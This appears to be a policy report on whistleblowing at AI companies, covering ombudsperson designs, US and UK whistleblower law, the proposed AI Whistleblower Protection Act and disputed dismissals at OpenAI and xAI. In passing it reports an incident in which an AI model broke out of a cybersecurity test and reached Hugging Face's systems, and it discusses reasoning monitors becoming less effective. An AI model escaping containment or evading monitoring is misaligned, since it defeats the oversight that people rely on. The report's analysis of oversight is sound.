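The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter called for a way for employees to take concerns to "an appropriate independent organization" as well as to boards and regulators, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. If an outside body also received an employee's report, the directors would know that someone else could ask how they had responded. The letter did not specify who would run or fund the organization.

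A single office could also serve the whole industry. It could notice if several companies were all dropping the same test. No single company could dismiss the office's staff, and employees could visit without their colleagues seeing. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law scholar, made a related proposal in *MIT Technology Review* in 2024 for a hotline where employees of AI companies could discuss a worry with an expert.

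Trade secrets are a harder problem for a shared office, because its staff would learn sensitive facts about competing companies. The companies would probably insist on limiting what employees could disclose, and the office might then understand too little to help. A handful of large companies would also fund the office, and could weaken it by cutting its budget together.

Another suggestion is a government office that takes anonymous reports of national security risks from AI, whether or not a company has broken its own commitments. Existing government channels, such as California's hotline and the European Commission's reporting tool, take reports but do not give neutral advice. A government office could have the legal power to demand an answer. Its staff would need enough technical knowledge to recognize a serious report, and it is unclear whether existing whistleblower programs have that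 knowledge. Many engineers who would talk to an ombudsperson would hesitate to contact the government about an uncertain worry.

None of these proposals settles every term that decides whether an ombudsperson is independent. The choices below seem the most workable.

| | Inside one company | Shared by the industry | Government office | Independent body alongside the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The board's safety committee | A panel that no member company controls | An official named under a statute | The body's own trustees |
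| Pay | The company, through a budget fixed for several years | A levy on all members, fixed in advance | Public money | Donations or a levy |
| Removal | Committee vote, for stated reasons | Panel vote, for stated reasons | Only on grounds in the statute | Trustees' vote |
| Access to staff and secrets | Clearance and direct contact | Whatever the members' contracts allow | Whatever the statute lets it demand | Only what employees may lawfully disclose, unless the company agrees to more |
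| Power to force a response | Deadline in the charter | Deadline in the members' contracts | Legal order | None, unless the company promises to answer |

An ombudsperson inside the company is the easiest to create and the most likely to get answers before a launch. An outside body would be more useful when the concern is about the directors, since an ombudsperson they appointed has nobody higher to go to.

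### Advice that AI employees can get now

AIWI's *Third Opinion* service does part of an ombudsperson's job by letting AI employees put a question to independent experts without revealing who they are, where they work or anything confidential. The employee submits the question through the Tor network, which hides where a message comes from, and receives a code for logging back in. AIWI helps reword the question, finds experts with no meaningful ties to the employee's company and relays their answers. The employee can suggest or reject experts. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

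The engineer could ask what would make one test of biological weapons risk an adequate replacement for another and apply the answer themselves, but could not ask whether their own company's substitute test was good enough. This restriction protects trade secrets, but the experts never see the evidence. Answers can take several weeks, which is too late for a release on Friday, although AIWI will try to hurry. AIWI has no power to make a company respond.

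An employee who is still worried can go to a support organization. AIWI's *Contact Hub* lists several, most of them free:

- Psst offers consultations covered by attorney-client privilege, with lawyers licensed in California. It also has an encrypted store that matches similar reports, so that people who saw the same problem can come forward together.
- The Signals Network provides help with legal representation, safe housing and money. It took about 40 cases in a year, a third of them in technology.
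- Whistleblower Aid represented Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal documents from Facebook. About half of its cases are in technology, and it charges only a small share of any award from the SEC.
- Protect, the British charity, advises on about 3,000 cases a year.

Most of these organizations lack AI expertise, so AIWI offers to bring in experts. The order in which an employee contacts them matters. AIWI warns that conversations with it are not legally privileged and could come out in a lawsuit, so the engineer should save the details for a lawyer. A lawyer can also advise the engineer on whether a planned disclosure is lawful, which an ombudsperson can't do.

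### Whether outside evaluators could take the role

In 2026 companies promised to let in a different kind of outsider. On September 12, OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators, who test models and safeguards. Later that month OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of the accord's four commitments was to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which leaves each company free to decide how much to share. The criticism is sound, although Koch is not a neutral observer because he founded AIWI.

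OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first embedded assessments on November 16, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The evaluators have some of what an ombudsperson would need, including an understanding of the technology. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it takes no payment for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Transluce can raise disputes about access directly with the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which will also receive its unredacted findings. OpenAI's reporting policy includes no such route for its own employees.

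The evaluators can't offer confidentiality, however. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer afraid of management would gain nothing by going to them. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either, and Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI responded that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

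Evaluators also find it hard to use what they learn from staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to answer, but only once the report is due.

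Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, because tests on a finished model miss dangers that arise earlier in development. Even with that access, an evaluator would not fit the role of ombudsperson well. Evaluators investigate and publish, which an ombudsperson must not do, and they need the company's agreement to return for the next assessment. Contact with them can also be risky for staff, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers suggests.

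The evaluators would be more useful as technical experts whom an ombudsperson consults. If OpenAI appointed an ombudsperson, it could let that person question the evaluators without naming the employee. Until then, it could let any employee speak privately to the evaluators about safety, provided the evaluators share what they hear only with the SSC. The committee would get the employee's account from someone able to judge it, and OpenAI's secrets would stay inside the company.

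## Legal protection for reports to a board and reports to a regulator

US whistleblower laws protect only certain kinds of report to certain recipients. An employee who confides only in an ombudsperson, or who writes to a director or a regulator, may therefore have no legal protection if a manager later fires them. For example, an engineer at a listed AI company who tells the compliance team about fraud has a federal claim if the company retaliates, but may have none for telling the same team that a model is dangerous.

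### Sarbanes-Oxley and reports inside the company

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies from firing, demoting, suspending, threatening or harassing employees for reporting fraud. The US government's whistleblower site reproduces the section in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*.

The employee must reasonably believe that someone has committed mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or has broken an SEC rule or a federal law against defrauding shareholders. The list does not include dangerous models, but a false statement to investors about a model's safety might qualify. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* gives the same account of the legal position of staff at listed companies with AI products.

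The report can go to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or anyone else "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate or stop misconduct. The provision does not mention directors. A member of the audit committee very probably qualifies, since the committee is in charge of complaints. A trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may not, because trustees don't work for Anthropic or investigate its staff. If OpenAI lists its shares, the chair of its Safety and Security Committee might not qualify either, because the chair cannot be a director of the company that builds the models. An employee can avoid this doubt by also sending the report to the compliance team.

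Section 806 covers employees of a listed company's subsidiaries, so it protects employees of xAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX. Anthropic's employees gained this protection only in November 2026, and OpenAI's employees will gain it if the company goes public. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Supreme Court has also extended the protection to employees of a listed company's contractors.

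An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee can take the case to federal court and have a jury hear it. An employee who wins can get the job back, with lost pay, interest and legal costs. The company cannot require staff to sign away these rights or to take such disputes to private arbitration.

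### Dodd-Frank and reports to the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets whistleblowers sue without first going to the Department of Labor, gives them longer to do so, and allows them to recover double their lost pay.

Somers, an employee of the data center company Digital Realty Trust, claimed protection under Dodd-Frank after reporting suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. In February 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. Vanatko (2018), in *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*, explains that the Court based its decision on Dodd-Frank's definition of a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, which Somers had not done.

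An employee who reports to both the company and the SEC keeps Dodd-Frank's protection even if the company retaliates only for the internal report. But the report to the SEC must be in writing, according to the National Law Review, and the SEC's rules require the employee to send it before the retaliation happens. An engineer who waits for the audit committee's response before writing to the SEC may not have Dodd-Frank's protection if the company retaliates first.

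Dodd-Frank also applies to employers whose shares are not listed. An OpenAI employee who believes the company has deceived its investors can therefore get federal protection by writing to the SEC, but not by writing only to OpenAI's board.

The US Chamber of Commerce had supported the narrow definition because it expected fewer lawsuits. Other commentators warned that employees would skip the internal report and go to the SEC. This is a problem for companies that want their directors to hear concerns first, because a careful lawyer now has reason to advise an employee to tell the SEC on the same day as the company. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill in March 2023 to restore the protection for internal reports, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

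### What an employee has to prove

Trevor Murray analyzed commercial mortgage securities at the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports were independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports, and the supervisor told him to write what the business wanted. UBS fired him soon afterward, although the supervisor had recently given him a strong review.

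A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that he must prove "retaliatory intent", meaning something like hostility. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. Under *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (Justia, 2024), the employee has to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The employer then has the same heavy burden as under SB 53 to prove that it would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had not made a report.

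After Murray's case, employees do not have to show that the manager who punished them bore a grudge. This helps employees of AI companies because a manager might sincerely believe that an engineer who keeps questioning launches is bad for the team, and remove the engineer for that reason.

In February 2025 the appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again, this time because the trial judge had let jurors count any factor that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The court held that a contributing factor must help cause the dismissal, so UBS did not have to pay the $903,300 verdict or $1.77 million in legal bills (Insurance Journal, 2025). On November 24, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*).

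Murray argued that the stricter test keeps employees from relying on evidence such as close timing, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). In a filing with the U.S. Supreme Court (2025), his lawyers counted eight other federal appeals courts that use the easier test. They had reason to make the disagreement look large, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has used the easier wording in a similar railroad case. An engineer in San Francisco therefore probably has less to prove than one in New York.

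### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report lawbreaking, whether or not their company is publicly traded. An engineer whom SB 53 doesn't protect can still rely on Section 1102.5 when reporting a breach of the company's published safety framework. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a statute or regulation. The law may not cover a report made only to an outside director, who may count as neither a superior nor a fellow employee, so here too it is safer to copy the compliance team.

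Each side's burden of proof is the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley. Since 2024, if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, California courts presume retaliation until the employer produces evidence of another reason.

### The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The UK's 1998 Act covers Google DeepMind's staff in London, among others. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The conditions become stricter as the information travels further from the employer:

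- **To the employer.** The worker needs only that reasonable belief.
- **To a regulator on the government's list.** The worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter is within the regulator's remit.
- **To the press or the public.** The worker must believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in the circumstances. Normally the worker must also have told the employer or a regulator already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The law waives this last condition for exceptionally serious matters.

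The list of wrongs includes danger to anyone's health or safety, so a worker can report a dangerous model without naming a law that it breaks. But the danger must be "likely", which the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted in *Kraus v Penna* as more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of a disaster at 5% might therefore have trouble qualifying for protection, although most people would want to hear about a risk of that size.

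British workers also face a harder test than Americans if they are dismissed. The disclosure must be the main reason for the dismissal, not just a contributing one.

### Dangers that break no law

Most US whistleblower laws require the employee to point to a violation. Few binding safety rules apply to AI companies, so an employee who correctly reports a serious danger may still have no legal claim.

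*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the example of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, in which a model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached Hugging Face's systems. No one can say with confidence that the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body, because poor containment of a test is not obviously illegal until something escapes.

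SB 53 protects some warnings of danger even when the employee doesn't allege that a law was broken, but it covers only certain employees and catastrophic risks. New York's general whistleblower law is broader. No federal law gives employees of private AI companies this protection, although federal civil servants have been protected for decades when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public.

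### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a bill in May 2025 that would bring that standard to AI. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect employees and contractors, current or former, at companies of any size. They could report:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal an advanced AI system;
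- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill would protect employees who report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, Congress, supervisors, or anyone working for the employer whom they reasonably believe can act on the problem. An employee who wins a claim would get their job back and double their lost pay. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers the protection for reports of danger the bill's most important feature.

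In a case under the law for civil servants, a federal appeals court decided what counts as "substantial and specific" by considering how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The case concerned Teresa Chambers, a police chief who had told *The Washington Post* that parks in Washington had too few officers. Under this test, a warning that AI might one day escape human control would probably be too vague, but a report that names a model due out on Friday, the test that colleagues skipped and what a user could do with the model would have a much better chance of qualifying.

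The words "failure to appropriately respond" are more troublesome. Gitau and colleagues, whose analysis AIWI published, object that the employee would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response to it, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response at all. They somewhat overstate the burden, because the bill protects an employee who reasonably believes that both exist, even if the employee is wrong. But the wording also creates a problem for internal reports. An engineer who discovers a danger and tells the board that afternoon is reporting something the company has not yet had a chance to respond to. Read literally, the bill might not protect that report, only a later one made after the company has failed to respond appropriately. Congress could fix this by deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose.

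The bill requires an employee to complain to the Department of Labor before suing. It borrows the procedures for that complaint from an aviation law, which allows only 90 days to file. Gitau and colleagues say the bill gives employees up to six years, but that limit applies to lawsuits.

### Other gaps that critics name

Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws too, since the states have moved faster than Congress. They also want it to cover outside evaluators, who may see a company misreport its test results but work for another organization, sometimes without a paid contract with the company. Leaving evaluators out becomes a more serious problem as companies let more of them in.

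The bill would double back pay but does not specify whether "back pay" includes shares the employee has not yet received. Self-reported figures put median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only salary, doubling it would roughly replace what the engineer had lost, leaving nothing extra to deter companies.

Employees on work visas risk losing their immigration status as well as their pay. Someone on an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship, usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor after losing a job. The Department of Labor may take longer than that to investigate a complaint, so Gitau and colleagues propose temporary permission to stay and work while the complaint is pending.

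The bill would stop a company from using a confidentiality agreement to take away an employee's protection, but it would not forbid agreements that scare employees out of reporting. The SEC has a rule against such agreements for reports to its own staff, and Gitau and colleagues suggest copying it.

They would also protect employees who go public when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent. They call this protection unprecedented in US law, which is not quite right. Chambers went to a newspaper, and in 2011 the board that hears federal employees' cases ordered the government to reinstate her. Extending such protection to employees of private companies would still be a large step, and Congress is more likely to accept the smaller changes.

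### Where the federal proposals stand

The bill went to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and BillTrack50 listed no later action as of May 2026. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The 2025 bill already covered contractors, though Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them. An amendment becomes part of the defense bill only if the Senate adopts it, and House and Senate negotiators can still remove it after that.

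The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals. None of them appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### One concern sent to four recipients

Suppose an engineer in California works for a listed AI company, in a job unrelated to catastrophic risk. The engineer finds that colleagues skipped a test of how a new model replies to suicidal users, and believes its replies will lead some users to harm themselves. No law or published framework requires the test. In a second version, the company has also told investors that it runs this test before every release, and the engineer reasonably believes this claim amounts to securities fraud.

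The table shows which statutes would protect the engineer from retaliation, depending on who receives the report.

| Recipient | Danger alone | Danger and a false statement to investors | Danger alone, if Grassley's bill becomes law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | None of those described here | Sarbanes-Oxley and section 1102.5, if the director counts as a recipient | Protected, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
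| The SEC | None of those described here | Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and section 1102.5 | Protected, on the same condition |
| California's Attorney General | None of those described here | Section 1102.5 | Probably protected, on the same condition |
| A newspaper | None of those described here | None of those described here | Not protected |

The false statement to investors affects the engineer's legal protection more than the danger to users does. Because of that statement, a report to the SEC has the strongest protection. Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect a report to the state Attorney General, because it covers reports to federal agencies but not state ones. If the engineer's job was to assess catastrophic risks and the danger was serious enough to count as one, SB 53 would add protection for some of these reports, but not for the one to the newspaper.

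Going to a newspaper is the riskiest choice in every case. Boeing fired two auditors who had talked to the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* about weaknesses in its accounting controls, and in 2011 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them. Talking to the press can also weaken a claim based on an earlier report to the board, because the company can argue that it would have fired anyone who leaked confidential information.

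If the engineer believes the company has misled investors, the safest course is to write to the compliance team, the audit committee and the SEC on the same day. If the concern is only about danger, the engineer has to rely mainly on the company's promise not to retaliate and should talk to a lawyer before sending anything.

### Whether internal reports are riskier

AIWI wrote in December 2025 that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had reported internally first, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC had documented involved people who first reported internally. People who advise whistleblowers often cite these two figures together. Together, the figures seem to show that most people report internally and that doing so is much more dangerous than going to a regulator.

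The 75% comes from the SEC's figures for the 2021 fiscal year. About 60% of that year's award recipients were current or former insiders, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. Just over 75% of those insiders had raised the problem internally or knew that the company was already aware of it. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb counts roughly 65 insiders, about 16 of whom had not reported internally. The 75% therefore describes about 49 people, less than half of that year's award recipients, and some of them may never have made an internal report.

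Award recipients are also an unusual group. The SEC pays only when a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), so people whose companies fixed the problem after an internal report mostly don't appear in the figures.

The 95% probably comes from a different source, which Kohn, Petit and colleagues summarize in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*. They studied published decisions in Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank retaliation cases from 2010 to 2018, not a set of cases documented by the SEC. In 19 of them, the whistleblower had won a ruling that the retaliation was illegal. Eighteen of the 19, or 95%, had reported only internally, and the other had reported both internally and externally. In a wider set of 102 cases, 91% of the employees alleged retaliation only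 for an internal report, 5% only for an external one and 4% for both. Kohn is a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and campaigns for the reforms that the article supports, but the counts are straightforward.

Neither figure measures how risky a route is. For that, one would need to know how many people used each route and how many of them suffered for it. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing, and 100 of them suffer retaliation, 95 after an internal report and 5 after going to a regulator. The relative risk depends entirely on how many chose each route:

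| Reported internally | Reported to a regulator | Risk of the internal route compared with the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 250 | About six times as high |
| 950 | 50 | The same |
| 980 | 20 | Less than half as high |

The 75% covers only people who eventually went to the SEC, so it leaves out those who reported only to their company, who make up nearly all of the 95%. The share of all whistleblowers who start inside the company could easily be higher than 75%, and a small increase would greatly change the result. Putting the 75% into the first row therefore doesn't show that internal reports are six times as dangerous.

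Reporting internally may still be riskier. A company often doesn't know who has written to the SEC, and a manager can't punish someone for a report the manager doesn't know about. Court cases can't show which route is riskier, because they omit people who settled, gave up or never sued. But Kohn and colleagues show that employees who prove retaliation have usually reported inside the company, and since *Digital Realty* most such employees have not had Dodd-Frank's protection.

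## Disputed dismissals at AI companies

Employees who have proved retaliation have usually done so in court, years after losing their jobs. The disputed dismissals at AI companies are more recent, and outsiders know about them mainly from what each side has posted online or told journalists. Three of the four cases here involve OpenAI and one involves xAI. They can't show which companies treat critics worst, because there are so few of them and most people who lose a job never make the news. In two of the cases, an employee says he was in contact with directors before the company dismissed him.

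### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He gave his account of his dismissal in a podcast interview in June 2024. Mowshowitz summarized it that month in *OpenAI #8*.

Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI had to protect its model weights and research secrets from spies, especially those of the Chinese Communist Party. He sent the memo to the board after a major security incident. He says human resources then gave him an official warning for doing so and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

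In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and fellow researcher Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The company had investigated internally, but Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner says the main charge concerned a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he says matched his team's public mission. It also accused him of holding back during the investigation because he could not remember who had received the document, and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. He says OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written the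 security memo.

In July 2024, OpenAI told *The New York Times* that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. It also said it had dealt with a 2023 breach, which the newspaper connected with his memo, and had told the board about it before he joined. Aschenbrenner says the incident happened after he wrote the memo, so he and OpenAI may be describing different events.

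If someone at OpenAI did tell him that the memo was the deciding factor, that would be close to an admission of retaliation. But his account is the only public evidence of this, and he had other conflicts with management. When the board briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023, Aschenbrenner refused to sign the employees' letter calling for the directors to resign. He says that before his dismissal OpenAI questioned him about his actions during those events and his team's loyalty to the company. The leak could have been a pretext for punishing him for refusing to sign the letter rather than for the memo.

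The alleged warning matters even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss him later. A formal warning for writing to the board discourages the employee, and any colleagues who hear about it, from doing so in future. OpenAI opened its hotline at about the time it dismissed him, so he probably had no anonymous way to raise the matter when he wrote to the directors.

OpenAI dismissed him shortly before he was due to receive equity worth nearly $1 million. He says the company offered it to him anyway if he signed its exit documents, and he refused. Few people could easily refuse that much money, and those who accept such terms may never give their account of what happened.

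### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive at OpenAI, opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that she and others at the company had raised concerns about how the feature might affect some users. She seems to have objected inside the company, and there is no sign that she took the matter to the board.

OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after a leave of absence. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that the company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee on the basis of sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

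The public record shows that she opposed the feature and that OpenAI later dismissed her, but not that it dismissed her because of her opposition or that she discriminated against anyone. OpenAI also had a duty to the employee whose treatment was in question, so it could not ignore a discrimination complaint because the accused executive had objected to a product. Nor could it use a weak complaint as a reason to dismiss her.

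This reason is especially hard for outsiders to check because OpenAI can't publish the details without exposing the man concerned. Keeping them private also makes the accusation harder for Beiermeister to disprove.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2024 and moved into a leadership position within months. On June 9, 2026, he sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in a California state court, three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes his claims.

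Kim says he complained repeatedly that xAI was neglecting safety, particularly in its chatbot Grok. According to the suit, this neglect "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from encouraging discrimination to helping spread weapons of mass destruction. The suit also alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. Kim says Ba abruptly dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

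The suit alleges retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law and seeks unspecified damages. The retaliation claim probably rests on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, because when Kim lost his job, SB 53 had not taken effect and SpaceX was not yet a listed company. The suit's emphasis on unlawful acts fits that section, which covers only reports of lawbreaking. xAI could reply that Kim was predicting violations rather than reporting them.

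In June the case was at its first stage, and neither company had responded to requests for comment, so only Kim's version was public. By then he had become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI. The job gives him an interest in how people see xAI, but it has no bearing on why Ba dismissed him.

If Kim's account is right, the timing suggests a weakness in relying on managers to pass concerns up. He had found a way to speak to the company's leaders without a hotline, but his supervisor could still remove him before the meeting.

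### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*).

Their work required them to deal with outsiders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let the evaluators METR and Redwood Research examine internal records. Korbak was METR's technical contact. Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, was trying to get several AI companies to promise not to build models that people can't monitor. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

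Many models reason in writing before they answer, so a person or another model can monitor that reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Korbak had investigated why this monitoring was becoming harder with OpenAI's Astra models. The three wanted companies to stop developing models in ways that would make it even harder, and they favored slower development. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing CNBC, notes that in September all three had publicly called for a slowdown or drawn attention to safety problems.

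None of the three has described filing a report through the Integrity Line. They raised their concerns at work and on social media, so the case isn't a direct test of OpenAI's written reporting procedure.

### What the three researchers say

Each of them describes a different reason for the dismissal.

Korbak says he learned in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says the only reason OpenAI gave was how he had communicated with METR. According to NPR, he said the company told him this only verbally and didn't specify any message or date. He maintains that talking to METR was his job.

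Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any. Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that Balesni discussed his work on industry-wide commitments with board members and top executives, and understood that senior people supported it. They say he also kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

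Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access so she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove it, but IT did not. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end her access.

The three also deny giving *The Information* the material for a September article about designs that would make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

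In their letter, the three mention a rumor inside OpenAI about "a shared board-level memo", but they don't say who supposedly wrote it, who shared it or with whom. They say OpenAI never raised it with them, so they could not respond to what they believe is a mistaken assumption. Passing a confidential board paper to outsiders would be serious, and would help explain why the company reacted so strongly. But a rumor is weak evidence, and the reasons they say they were given do not include a memo.

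### What OpenAI says

On October 9, the day after the three published their letter, OpenAI defended the dismissals on X. CBS News quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said it had found a significant breach of trust that went further than the three had disclosed. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and praised the researchers' work and willingness to challenge ideas.

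OpenAI told NPR that Korbak and Balesni had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The word "beyond" suggests that contact with the evaluators was part of the case, which partly fits what the two say they heard. METR declined to comment.

OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three researchers had violated, or how it protects employees who raise safety concerns, Bot Mutiny reports. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company's most specific explanation was that its work requires "a high degree of trust".

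According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for a slower pace of development, and there is no sign that the company has dismissed them in large numbers. This counts in OpenAI's favor, because calling for a slowdown was evidently not enough to lose someone their job. But the company had a stronger motive to remove Korbak and Balesni than to remove the average signatory, because they had helped outsiders examine its most embarrassing failure or tried to restrict the kinds of model it could build.

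The evidence so far doesn't show that OpenAI's reason was false. It better supports the researchers' narrower complaint that the company never clearly explained what they had done wrong.

### The letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies

The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which they say share responsibility for overseeing safety at OpenAI. Of the three, only the SSC can stop a release.

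They did not ask for their jobs back. They asked OpenAI to:

- keep its promise to bring outside evaluators into the company, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR;
- avoid developments that would make its most advanced models harder to monitor;
- reaffirm publicly that employees may raise concerns inside and outside the company;
- set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations;
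- circulate the letter widely among staff.

An unnamed research leader told OpenAI staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations. In November OpenAI included METR among the evaluators it brought inside, so one thing the three had feared did not happen. But agreeing with recommendations about future work doesn't show whether the dismissals were fair.

By early December 2026, none of the three bodies appears to have replied publicly, and nobody appears to have announced an outside review or a lawsuit. The SSC may have looked into the matter privately. It has good reason to, because two of the researchers had investigated a major safety failure, and when the next failure occurs, other employees will remember what happened to those researchers.

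If Balesni did discuss his work with board members, those directors are witnesses. They could confirm that they knew what he was sharing, or explain that they had supported the goal without approving the disclosures. Any who sit on the SSC should stay out of its inquiry. The committee could hire an outside law firm to interview the directors, as Barclays' board did in Jes Staley's case.

Balesni's case also shows the limits of talking to directors informally. An employee can leave a friendly conversation believing that a director gave permission, while the director remembers only expressing interest. A short follow-up email saying what the employee plans to share, and with whom, would protect both of them.

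### When safety work conflicts with confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep safety information secret. Explaining how a model escaped its test environment could help someone repeat the escape, and details of a new design could help a competitor. In 2024 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued against letting safety staff disclose confidential information on their own judgment. He said leaks could be dangerous, and that staff had been free to discuss the risks of AI in public because they kept the company's secrets.

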